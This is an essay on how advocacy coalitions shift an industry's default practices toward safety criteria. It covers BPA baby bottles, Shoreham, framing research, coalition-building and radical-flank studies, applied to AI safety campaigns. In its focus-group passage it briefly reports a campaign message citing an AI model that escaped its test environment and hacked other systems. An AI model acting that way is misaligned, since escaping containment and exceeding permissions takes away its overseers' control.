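# How advocacy coalitions move an industry's default practices toward safety criteria

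## What does it mean to change an industry's default practice?

Advocacy coalitions are alliances of organisations and people from different sectors who coordinate over time to change a practice or a policy. Many lobby governments. Others go straight to companies, and some of these want a whole industry to treat a long-standing practice as unsafe and stop it. Campaigners have tried this with timber firms, clothing brands, mines, chemical plants, carmakers and makers of genetically modified seed, and more recently with companies that develop artificial intelligence. Often no law requires the change, and the pressure comes from investors, customers, insurers or employees who have started to ask for it.

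An advocacy coalition tries to change an industry's default practice, which is what companies do when nobody asks for anything special and what a newcomer would copy. The coalition wants to replace it with a practice that meets a safety criterion, meaning a stated test of harm or risk that a product, site or process must pass before a company builds it, sells it or keeps it running. Plastic baby bottles are a convenient example of both, partly because that fight ended long enough ago for us to see the outcome.

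### The baby bottle

In the mid-2000s, ordinary plastic baby bottles sold in the US were polycarbonate, a rigid clear plastic made from the chemical bisphenol A (BPA). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates materials that touch food, allowed it. European and Japanese regulators did too (Gunther, *Wal-Mart*, Fortune, 2008), although animal studies had linked small doses of BPA to cancer and other health problems. Polycarbonate was the default in the sense that a new bottle maker who gave the matter no thought would have used it.

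Campaign groups then gave people a reason to think about BPA in bottles. One group had bottles from four well-known brands filled with water and heated to 80 degrees Celsius for 24 hours to mimic repeated washing. According to ABC News' *Wal-Mart, Target And Other Chains Continue to Sell Baby Bottles*, between 4.7 and 8.3 parts per billion of BPA leached out, and the group's spokesman called for a phase-out. By 18 April 2008, the water-bottle maker Nalgene and Wal-Mart's Canadian stores had agreed to phase out BPA, and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Praise Nalgene and Wal-Mart Canada* (2008) urged Wal-Mart's American stores to follow. They soon did, as did CVS and Toys "R" Us. That October, the attorneys general of Connecticut, New Jersey and Delaware asked six major bottle makers to drop the chemical. Scientific American's *Companies voluntarily banish BPA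 from bottles* reported that all six had agreed by March 2009.

The safety criterion in this case is that the bottle contains no BPA, which fits on a label and is easy for shoppers to understand. But it tests for an ingredient rather than for harm, so a bottle could meet the criterion and still be harmful.

### A concession, a norm and a safer product

People who say that a campaign "worked" can mean quite different things, and it is common to slide from one to another.

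People who say an industry's default practice has changed may mean that a company made a concession, a public agreement to some or all of what the campaign demanded. Wal-Mart's announcement was a concession, but it did not commit the company to any view about BPA. When Gunther asked why Wal-Mart would pull a legal product of disputed safety while still selling cigarettes, a spokeswoman answered, "We sell products our customers want to buy." A concession also doesn't necessarily change what other companies do. Whole Foods had stopped selling BPA bottles several years before 2008, and the rest of the trade carried on as before.

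Changing an industry's default practice may mean changing what its producers normally do. There is unusually good evidence of such a change for baby bottles. In 2011 the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, petitioned the FDA to remove baby bottles and toddlers' spill-proof cups from the permitted uses of polycarbonate, on the ground that nobody made them that way any more. It supported the petition with a poll of resin producers holding over 97 percent of world capacity. To their knowledge, none of them still sold resin for such products bound for the American market. The FDA agreed to the change in *Indirect Food Additives* (2012). One member of the public objected that a new producer might return to polycarbonate. The FDA rejected the objection because its rules would no longer authorise the use, and the law treats food containing an unapproved additive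 as adulterated. A new producer in 2012 therefore had to follow the new default.

The FDA amended the rule because companies had abandoned that use of BPA. It said this was not a finding about safety, and it declined to consider comments about whether BPA was harmful. So a campaign's criterion can become part of a regulation without the regulator deciding the safety question that started the campaign.

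Or they may mean that the product is safer, which is presumably what parents cared about. The evidence for this is much weaker. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies of two BPA substitutes and found that their hormonal potency was of the same order of magnitude as BPA's. Twenty-five of the studies were in vitro only, and the review covers the substitutes in general, not the particular plastics that replaced polycarbonate in bottles. But *Mitigating Dietary Bisphenol Exposure Through the Gut Microbiota* describes bisphenol S as a starting material for polyether sulfone, a plastic used in baby bottles. A more recent review, *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates*, notes that scientists know considerably less about the substitutes than about BPA, and warns against assuming that the substitutes are safer.

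Some babies may have benefited, since some parents switched to glass and some of the new plastics may well be better. But adopting a norm commits manufacturers only to what it specifies. The "BPA-free" test named one substance and did not measure hormonal activity, so a manufacturer could pass it by swapping in a close chemical relative.

### Politics without the state

The economist David Baron gave this kind of conflict its usual name, "private politics." *Private Politics* (Baron 2003) uses the term for conflicts that the parties fight and settle without relying on lawmaking or the courts, which is why they are "private." They are "politics" because people are trying to further their interests by imposing their will on others. In practice, the term covers attempts to change what companies do by direct pressure rather than through the state.

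A private campaign needs to persuade only the managers of one company, but the commitment it wins binds only that company and lasts as long as someone outside the courts has the means and patience to enforce it. Lobbyists for a law must persuade a legislature or an agency, and opponents can block their efforts at many points. If the law passes, it binds every firm in the jurisdiction, including little-known ones, and officials enforce it.

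Campaigners settle for changing an industry's practices mostly because they have given up on changing public policy. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) reports that many activists had come to think public politics was too easily blocked. After the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, failed to get the Senate to raise fuel economy standards, it announced that it was going to the customers instead. *Understanding Social Movements, Contentious and Private Politics, and Their Consequences* (Soule, 2009) points to a longer trend in which corporations gained power while regulators and trade unions lost it.

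A concession from one company may also affect the rest of its industry. Baron and Diermeier explain why a coalition that wants to change an industry might target a single firm. Motorists can avoid one brand of petrol much more easily than they can avoid petrol altogether. And if the first target gives in, its competitors may change before they are targeted themselves. The company that conceded may even help persuade them, since it now bears a cost that they do not. After Citigroup accepted the demands of the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group that was targeting banks over destructive projects in poor countries, its chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase and urge them to make similar changes. Baron and Diermeier call the industry-wide result private regulation. Whether the first company gives in depends largely on whether it expects the campaign or the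 concession to cost it more.

Few industries change a default practice without some government involvement. *Managing Protest* (Balsiger, 2014) describes companies that regulate themselves because they fear a law, and activists who turn to companies because a law has stalled. Government was involved in the bottle campaign from early on. Two congressmen were investigating BPA, and Canada was moving to ban it from baby bottles. A letter from three attorneys general did not have the force of law, but most companies would take it more seriously than a letter from a customer. *Toxic BPA* (National Work Group for Safe Markets, 2011) reports that nearly a dozen states had restricted the chemical by October 2011. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the change retailers would have made on their own.

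### Exit, voice and a hold on the company

Most thinking about how people discipline a failing organisation goes back to the economist Albert O. Hirschman, who in 1970 distinguished exit from voice. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere, a shareholder sells or an employee resigns. Voice means staying and pressing for change.

Easy exit tends to crowd out voice. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* quotes Hirschman on the "Wall Street rule", by which investors who dislike a company's management sell its stock. He cites a complaint in a manual that the rule perpetuates bad management. Hirschman blamed the ready supply of other shares to buy, which makes speaking up unthinkable for all but the most committed shareholders. Exit by customers also hurts a company more than exit by shareholders, because a customer who changes brands takes revenue away, while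 a shareholder who sells passes the share to a buyer who may care less about the issue than the seller did.

Shareholders, customers, employees and insurers can influence a company by withdrawing their votes, purchases, labor or coverage, or by attaching conditions to them. A campaign group usually has no such formal leverage. De Bakker and den Hond (2007), in *Activist Group Tactics to Influence Companies*, find the occasional success of such groups hard to understand because, from the firm's perspective, they lack a well-developed basis for bargaining.

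Outsiders change an industry's default practice in large part by getting other companies to stop doing business with it. Baron and Diermeier describe how the Rainforest Action Network wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forest. Boise Cascade had no public image to damage, so the group targeted businesses that did, the copy-shop chain Kinko's and the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's. Once these had agreed to stop selling old-growth products, Boise Cascade stood to lose part of its market, and it agreed to stop the logging. Baron and Diermeier also describe a far more aggressive campaign, in which the animal rights group Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty targeted an animal-testing company's bank, insurance broker and auditor, and even local taxi firms.

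A coalition can use a customer's leverage over a supplier only if the customer can do without that supplier. Home Depot could buy other wood. A company that makes a technology its customers cannot easily replace may be harder to pressure this way than one that only resells it.

The line between insiders and outsiders is somewhat blurred. *Social Movements, Civil Society and Corporations* (de Bakker, den Hond and colleagues, 2013) reviews research on employees and investors who organise inside companies much as a movement would outside them, most of which finds them connected to wider movements. The distinction is still useful because it draws attention to what a company would lose by saying no.

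### "Advocacy coalition" as a term of art

The National Work Group for Safe Markets, an alliance of environmental health groups that campaigned against BPA, was an advocacy coalition in the ordinary sense. Political scientists also use the phrase in a more specific sense, which comes from the advocacy coalition framework, a theory of how government policy changes that Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith devised in the 1980s. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, by Jenkins-Smith and Weible, shows that scholars still apply and revise the theory more than thirty years later.

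In *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible start from the policy subsystem, the specialists who regularly try to influence one area of policy in one territory, such as water policy in California. They include legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers, journalists and some judges. Their beliefs come in three layers: very general values at the bottom, "policy core" beliefs about the whole area in the middle, and opinions about detailed rules at the top. Policy core beliefs include how serious the area's problems are and how far government should step in. People who share these beliefs and coordinate to a nontrivial degree form an advocacy coalition. A subsystem generally has two to five coalitions, and the theory is meant to explain how they interact over a decade or more.

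In this account, rivals seldom persuade each other. People filter out unwelcome evidence and see their opponents as more wicked and more powerful than they are, a tendency Sabatier calls the devil shift. New information can change views on details, but major change usually takes a shock, such as an economic crisis, a change of government or a disaster, though the 2007 version also allows for negotiated agreements. Critics have long objected that shared beliefs do not show that people work together. Weible addressed this objection in a dispute over California's marine reserves by asking participants whom they sought to coordinate with, and they tended to name people who shared their beliefs.

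In this framework, the BPA dispute had at least two advocacy coalitions. One consisted of campaign groups and sympathetic scientists and congressmen. The other was the chemical industry and its defenders, though people wouldn't ordinarily call them an advocacy coalition. The framework is about government policy, so it does not apply directly to a campaign aimed at Wal-Mart, but its pessimism about persuasion seems to apply there too. When the FDA granted the industry's petition in 2012, the American Chemistry Council still maintained in its statement, *FDA Acts on ACC Petition, Changes Rule Regulating BPA in Baby Bottles*, that governments around the world supported BPA's safety in food packaging. The industry had changed its practice without changing its beliefs. Private politics is therefore quicker than waiting for companies to change their minds, but the new practice then depends on companies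 that may see no point in it.

### A sequence to test

Put together, these pieces suggest an order of events that successful campaigns might be expected to follow:

1. Somebody calls an accepted practice unsafe.
2. A party with a hold on the company takes up the demand.
3. One company concedes.
4. Somebody writes a standard that other companies can adopt.
5. Somebody checks whether they comply.

This hypothesis could be wrong in several ways. Competitors might ignore the first concession. The law might change the practice without any help from the campaign. Companies might sign the standard and carry on as before, which Balsiger would class as a concession in words but not in substance. It also matters a good deal who writes the standard. In Balsiger's example, large banks answered campaigners with the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social guidelines, but applied them only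 to project finance and left out the accountability mechanisms that activists had demanded.

Baby bottles fit the sequence only roughly. The accusation, the retailers' demand and the early concessions came in about the expected order, except that Whole Foods had acted earlier without setting off further changes. The federal standard came last, at the industry's own request, after the practice had already changed. There was little checking. The FDA relied on the industry's petition and poll, and it set aside proposals to require labels or to limit measured BPA as outside the petition's scope. People remember this campaign because it succeeded, so even a perfect fit would provide little evidence about how often the sequence breaks down.

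The AI industry's closest thing to a written standard is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its most advanced models for and what it will do if it finds them. Each developer writes its own framework, so it sets the test it has to pass.

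## How does framing turn an accepted practice into a safety problem?

People won't demand that a company stop a practice until they see it as a problem, and they usually don't see an accepted practice that way. Campaigners try to change this by framing the practice, which means presenting it so that an audience sees a particular problem, cause and remedy. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford developed much of the vocabulary of framing in the 1980s, while trying to explain why people join some movements and ignore others.

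Snow and Benford identified three framing tasks for movements. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and its cause, prognostic framing proposes a remedy, and motivational framing gives people a reason to act. The diagnosis limits which remedies make sense. Once campaigners had blamed BPA for making baby bottles unsafe, the obvious remedy was a bottle without BPA.

In this theory, a frame "resonates" when an audience takes it up. That depends partly on the frame's credibility, meaning whether its claims are consistent, fit what people can see for themselves, and come from someone they trust. It also depends on how closely the problem touches the audience's values, daily lives and familiar stories. This checklist is useful to campaigners, but it is suspiciously easy to apply after a campaign has won, because an analyst can nearly always find something that the frame resonated with.

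Movements can also grow by frame bridging, which connects compatible complaints from separate groups. PauseAI and Pull the Plug tried this in February 2026 with a march past AI companies' London offices. PauseAI wants a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, while Pull the Plug, a new group, calls for citizens' assemblies on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. The marchers agreed on slowing down, though some were worried about human extinction and others about jobs, art or democracy.

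### Shoreham

When the Long Island Lighting Company planned a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, east of New York City, the public favoured it. People discussed the plant mainly as a way to supply energy, and on those terms the company had a good case. Opponents began protesting after the project won initial approval, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania gave them an example of what they feared.

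Opponents of the nuclear plant on Long Island argued that it endangered the people living around it and that the company did not take this seriously. Their remedy was to refuse it a licence. Long Island is narrow and the roads off it run west through New York City, so residents could easily picture themselves stuck in traffic during a meltdown, which gave them a reason to act. The argument moved from energy supply to safety and emergency planning.

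Making evacuation the safety criterion was clever. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required workable emergency plans around nuclear plants, and in 1983 Suffolk County, where Shoreham lies, concluded that no evacuation plan would work. The company could not meet the criterion by changing its product, as the bottle makers had done, because adding safety systems to the reactor would not make a narrow island easier to evacuate. Investors lost confidence, costs rose, and the company abandoned the finished plant before it ever went into commercial operation.

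It is hard to say how much the framing contributed. Without Three Mile Island, opponents of nuclear power would have had much less evidence for their safety argument, and without a licensing process they would have had nowhere to use it. Reframing probably let them take advantage of an accident and a licensing veto that they had not brought about.

### From an industry to a named company

Shoreham's opponents had a single plant to stop, but a coalition that objects to an industry-wide practice has to move from a general complaint to a specific company that can be held responsible. Colorado State University's *Research identifies tactics for successful activist campaigns* describes a study by Theodore Waldron, Gideon Markman and two colleagues of how campaigners do this. They examined campaigns by groups such as Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals against companies including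 Home Depot and McDonald's, and divided the campaigns into three phases.

In the initiation phase, campaigners call an industry-wide practice socially or environmentally unacceptable. Companies answer that the practice is acceptable and that everyone does it. This is a natural defence, since a default practice is widespread almost by definition. In the translation phase, campaigners blame particular firms for the problem, and the firms deny being directly responsible. In the intensification phase, campaigners increase the pressure, and companies tend to spend less effort disputing the accusation and more resisting the demand for change.

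The claims also change as a campaign progresses. Successful campaigns opened mainly with arguments about ethics and law, the consequences of doing nothing, and the available alternatives. Stigma and charges of hypocrisy worked best once activists could attach them to a named company. Appeals to commercial benefit, including praise for firms that had already changed, worked best in the translation phase. Campaigns failed when activists kept changing their message or tactics, or were too aggressive or too passive. Companies that had dealt with activists before were harder to move, as were decentralised ones such as franchises.

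Activists tend to play down their failures, so the researchers had trouble finding failed campaigns to compare with the successful ones. They also note earlier findings that such publicity campaigns have a negligible effect on companies' long-term profits. If that is right, the frame succeeds largely by influencing executives, who give in because they expect the public to believe it.

Companies offer frames of their own as well as denials. Seed companies, for example, presented genetically modified crops as a way to feed the world. AI developers start with an advantage. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) finds that the public generally sees technology as a tool for making life easier, and so as fundamentally good, which makes it harder for people to think critically about harm. The economist Abel Brodeur reports that describing AI's environmental impact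 in positive terms lowered support for regulation in an online experiment with 2,142 people in the US.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Campaigners disagree about what the problem with AI is. Some warn that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Others object that this risk is speculative and that focusing on it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

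Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, most of them in the US. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

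The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The closest result to a distraction effect was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In that experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

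So readers don't seem to stop caring about bias when they see headlines about extinction, at least right after reading them, which counts against the simple version of the objection. But critics often worry about institutions rather than readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A regulator with a fixed budget may have to choose between working on extinction and working on bias, even if people can worry about both.

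The institutional version also has problems. It often claims that hype about extinction makes AI sound powerful and attracts investment, which crowds out attention to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry. It adds that companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. Neither side has much direct evidence about how funders and regulators would have behaved without the talk of extinction.

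### Which harms make people act?

A frame that does no damage to other causes may still fail to recruit people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to get them to act, for example by contacting a representative or signing a petition. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Respondents repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the strongest and the weakest. Jobs ranked highest, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last.

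Asking people to pick the best and worst of four messages ranks the messages but doesn't show how many people each would move, and the lowest-ranked one might still move some. Several of the researchers also work for organisations that campaign or communicate on these issues. Still, British evidence supports the lowest ranking. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, reported a preregistered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

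Jobs led in the American test but did only moderately well in the British one. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) cite research by Social Change Lab in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. Concern evidently differs from willingness to act, and Social Change Lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, calls the distance between them a "mobilization gap". Polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite put concern about losing control of AI at around 60 percent, about the same as the 57 percent worried about jobs in their own five-country survey. People seem to worry about the catastrophe but not to see anything they can do about it.

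Some evidence suggests that when warnings about AI risk fail to persuade, the problem is the presentation rather than the subject. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which a vivid story with an identifiable victim made a future AI catastrophe compelling. Longer exposure may also help. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk, where the median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent. Estimates changed most among people who knew least about the subject. But the survey had no comparison group, and an audience with a median estimate of 50 percent before the talk is hardly typical.

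### Should a campaign lead with extinction?

The case for leading with everyday harms is that a coalition needs large numbers of people to care enough to act, and these harms get them to. Trippenbach and colleagues give psychological reasons to expect this: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Well-publicised warnings in 2023 about extinction barely affected internet searches for "AI regulation", but searches rose clearly after news coverage in August 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots. On this view, everyday harms create public demand that can then support broader rules.

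The best reply is that if the diagnosis limits what people ask for, a campaign about everyday harms may win only everyday remedies. This has arguably happened already. The Contentious Politics of AI Network records that the leading AI developer Anthropic responded to the outcry over data centres by pledging to cover the extra energy costs they create, and that most of the large technology firms then signed up too. That matters to people with high electricity bills, but it puts no limit on AI models' capabilities. Campaigns about jobs have a similar problem. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their work but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

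80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues for speaking openly about catastrophe. Large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, it says, but few people treat the issue as a top priority. A government that made it a top priority could stop a race to superintelligence fairly easily, because the work depends on a few thousand experts and on machines from a handful of factories. People also take their cues from those they trust, so the worry looks unreasonable when those who share it keep quiet. Politicians from different parties have signed declarations on extreme AI risk, which suggests that a frame can work on a smaller audience even if it fails with the general public.

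The message tests support the first camp on how to get the public to act. They didn't measure whether a movement built on jobs or electricity bills would later demand tests for catastrophic capabilities, and the strategy depends on that. One could find historical cases on either side. A coalition that leads with everyday harms therefore has good reason to write its safety criterion early, before a company offers it an easier concession.

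A single frame may also appeal to both people worried about extinction and people worried about their jobs, since both can object to a few companies making the decision for them. *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, found that reining in the power of technology billionaires was the only message that reached both Green voters and supporters of the right-wing party Reform. It is less clear what safety criterion follows from this frame.

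### What persuades people inside a company?

A campaign's frame eventually has to persuade managers and engineers, who hear different arguments than the public does. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products. "Responsible AI" here covers work on issues such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Awareness of this work has risen considerably since 2019, but more than 120 of the studies report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development.

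Staff who want more support for this work often tell their leaders that it will help long-term profit and reputation by keeping customers' trust and reducing later legal trouble. Customer demand is a more immediate argument. In two of the studies, work on making AI systems explainable gained ground once teams could show that customers wanted it. Existing and expected regulation is also a powerful argument, especially in firms with established compliance departments. Making the work less laborious helps too.

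A manager can accept any of these arguments without believing that the product is unsafe. That makes them easier to win, but practitioners in many of the studies warned that profit-based arguments tend to produce superficial compliance. A company persuaded that fairness is good for its brand may do only as much as helps the brand. In one earlier study, employers had told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than to look for harmful bias. Outside campaigners can strengthen these arguments inside a company by making customer demand visible or a scandal more likely, though the company may then focus on avoiding the scandal.

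Deng and colleagues' evidence is mostly practitioners' own accounts of what works. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The message experiments compare frames properly, but they record what members of the public think or say they would do, usually within minutes of reading. The closest they come to measuring behaviour is in the Social Change Lab trial, where more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. None of them tests whether a frame changes an AI developer's decision. Companies did change course in the Shoreham and baby bottle cases, but governments were intervening at the same time, so neither case can show what the framing would have achieved alone.

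## Who joins these coalitions, and do radical members help or hurt?

Frame bridging can unite groups that have much less in common than the London marchers did. In March 2026 the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the themes of the declaration's 34 principles include keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power and making companies accountable. Bannon and the teachers' union probably agree on little else, but they can support the declaration without sharing the broad policy beliefs that hold a coalition together in Sabatier's framework.

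### What allies gain and what they give up

Allies can reach different audiences. Union members may listen to their union about AI when they would ignore a computer scientist, and a Republican legislator can more easily support a demand that Bannon has endorsed. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed the declaration, which gives the unions and churches some technical backing. Allies can also divide the work. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from technology, helped coordinate the declaration while running an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states.

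A coalition this broad needs a message that all its audiences will accept, and one may exist. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. One argument for safety guardrails worked with all of them. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. This suggests that a campaign can raise catastrophe without leading with it, though reacting well to a message in a focus group takes much less commitment than joining a coalition.

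Broader coalitions usually make vaguer demands, because they can ask only for what every member will accept. Members also disagree about compromises. If a company offers age limits on its chatbots, a child-safety group may reasonably be satisfied and leave the coalition, even though the offer does nothing for allies who worry about losing control of AI.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found something like this trade-off in an experiment with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, and all of them could then choose one of three matching petitions. About 3 percent signed one on Change.org, and 52 percent of those signers chose the balanced petition. But reading a balanced or optimistic statement made people about 3 percentage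 points less willing to sign any petition. A compromise may therefore be the most popular option and still make people less inclined to act.

### From the pause letter to the Pro-Human declaration

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training state-of-the-art systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who then started his own AI company. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) credits the letter with prompting discussion of regulation and safety audits, but the laboratories did not pause.

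The letter also put off potential allies. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says many AI ethics researchers were angry because they thought the 2023 warnings about superintelligence dwelt on long-term projections and neglected the social side of the problem. Critics including Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, pointed out that some leading signatories ran AI companies and had the power to pause. Whittaker nevertheless endorsed the 2026 declaration. Its demands include criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm, mandatory labels on AI-generated content and a ban on legal personhood for AI systems. People can support all of these without taking a view on superintelligence. But a developer could meet the labeling demand and still have a dangerous model.

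In October 2025, another statement called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Its backers included Meghan Markle, Bannon and an AI adviser to the Pope, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Conservatives have since formed the Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition whose members include the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* reports that the alliance plans to spend at least eight figures in 2026 on advertising and on lobbying federal and state governments. The alliance wants "common-sense" guardrails and opposes efforts to eliminate state protections. Almost anyone can support guardrails described that way, and an AI company could plausibly say it already has them.

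PauseAI has a narrower membership and a bolder demand. It wants governments to impose a pause, and it tries to show politicians that some voters care.

The 2023 letter addressed the laboratories, while the later coalitions mostly address governments and voters, presumably in part because asking the laboratories had failed. The activist Guido Reichstadter, however, went on hunger strike to demand that Anthropic pause its work towards artificial general intelligence until safety rules were in place. Investors and employees also press companies directly, through their own coalitions and open letters.

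### Did AI safety groups neglect coalition-building?

Some supporters of AI safety think these alliances should have come much sooner. They say the field produced many papers and policy proposals but made little effort to work with unions, churches or local campaigns. *Go Mobilize*, which drew lessons for AI from the protests against genetically modified crops, identified a lack of political allies as the main thing holding AI protests back. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* urges people who work on AI to make the issue relevant to movements for economic populism.

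The usual argument against demanding a pause was that a pause was politically hopeless, that the demand would alienate moderate supporters, and that researchers with no organising experience might do more harm than good. The last point has some merit, but moderation did not win the companies over either. Leading AI companies strongly opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest AI models, and the governor vetoed it.

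In mid-2025, a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for a decade prompted the editor of Transformer to remark that the AI safety movement kept losing every major policy fight. Within a day the proposal collapsed, as Transformer admitted with some embarrassment in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. According to *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, the attempt provoked an alliance of technology policy veterans, consumer advocates, antitrust groups and AI engineers who had grown rich from the technology they feared. The editor's criticism was fair for the earlier years but is less so now, although much of the new alliance formed in response to the industry's attempt to block state regulation.

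### What radical tactics cost the people who use them

A movement's radical flank consists of members whose demands or tactics are more extreme than those of its moderates. It could help or hurt the moderates. A group with a petition may look reasonable next to people who block roads, or the public may lump the two together and dislike both.

Protesters who block roads generally lose support. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff report six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total (Dolan 2020, *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*), on causes such as animal rights and opposition to abortion or Donald Trump. People who read about vandalism or blocked highways supported the movement less than people who read about milder protests. In an early version of one experiment, average support for a fictional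 animal rights group was 3.07 when its members marched peacefully and 2.60 when they broke into a testing facility.

Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less. In five of the six experiments, this also reduced support for the cause itself, largely regardless of participants' politics. Extreme protests against Trump even made participants more willing to support him.

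The dilemma is that extreme actions also attract publicity and can pressure institutions. Activists may not see the trade-off clearly. In the early version, those willing to use extreme tactics believed the tactics would win popular support.

### Can radicals help the moderates?

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Their first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 American participants, and their second, on climate change, had 1,656. Everyone read about two groups. The researchers varied the first group's tactics, from peaceful marches to property damage or violence, and separately varied how radical its aims were. The description of the second, moderate group stayed the same.

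People supported the moderate group more after reading about another group's radical tactics. On animal rights, support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group was radical and 5.01 when the other group was peaceful. On climate, the figures were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Willingness to attend the moderate group's event or sign its petition also rose, from 48.9 to 53.1 out of 100. Participants thought the moderate group's tactics less radical by contrast, identified with it more and so supported it more. Republicans and Democrats reacted the same way.

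Radical tactics reduced support for the radical group itself. In the animal rights experiment, its support was 2.99 with radical tactics and 3.94 with peaceful ones, so the moderates gained about a quarter of what the radicals lost. Support for the wider cause did not fall in either experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results. One possible reason is that participants in the later experiments also read about a moderate group, so they could reject the radicals without rejecting the cause.

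Only radical tactics increased support for the moderates. A group with a radical demand, to end all fossil fuel use within a year, was less popular than one that wanted to phase out some uses over fifteen years, but it didn't increase support for the moderate group. This counts against a common argument for PauseAI, that demanding a pause makes audits and safety tests look moderate. PauseAI's demand is radical, but its protests are legal and not disruptive, so these results suggest it wouldn't help the moderates much. The argument may still be right over several years if hearing a demand repeatedly makes it respectable, which an experiment lasting a few minutes couldn't detect.

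Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Outside the laboratory, opponents can also try hard to persuade people that the moderates and radicals are the same. Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found that a radical flank raised support for moderates in a British dispute over university catering. In an American dispute over fracking, the only effect on support was a drop for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme protests reduced support for the activists but increased concern about climate change. Governments may also react badly. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* notes that several countries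 have passed stricter protest laws in response to climate activism.

No experiment seems to have tested these effects with AI protests. A hunger strike is drastic but harms only the striker and disrupts little, so the findings on vandalism and roadblocks may not apply. Those findings are more relevant to the violence over AI that has begun to appear. Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* mentions Molotov cocktails thrown at chief executives' homes and shots fired at city councillors' doors. A campaign's opponents have an obvious reason to suggest it is linked to such attacks, whether or not it is.

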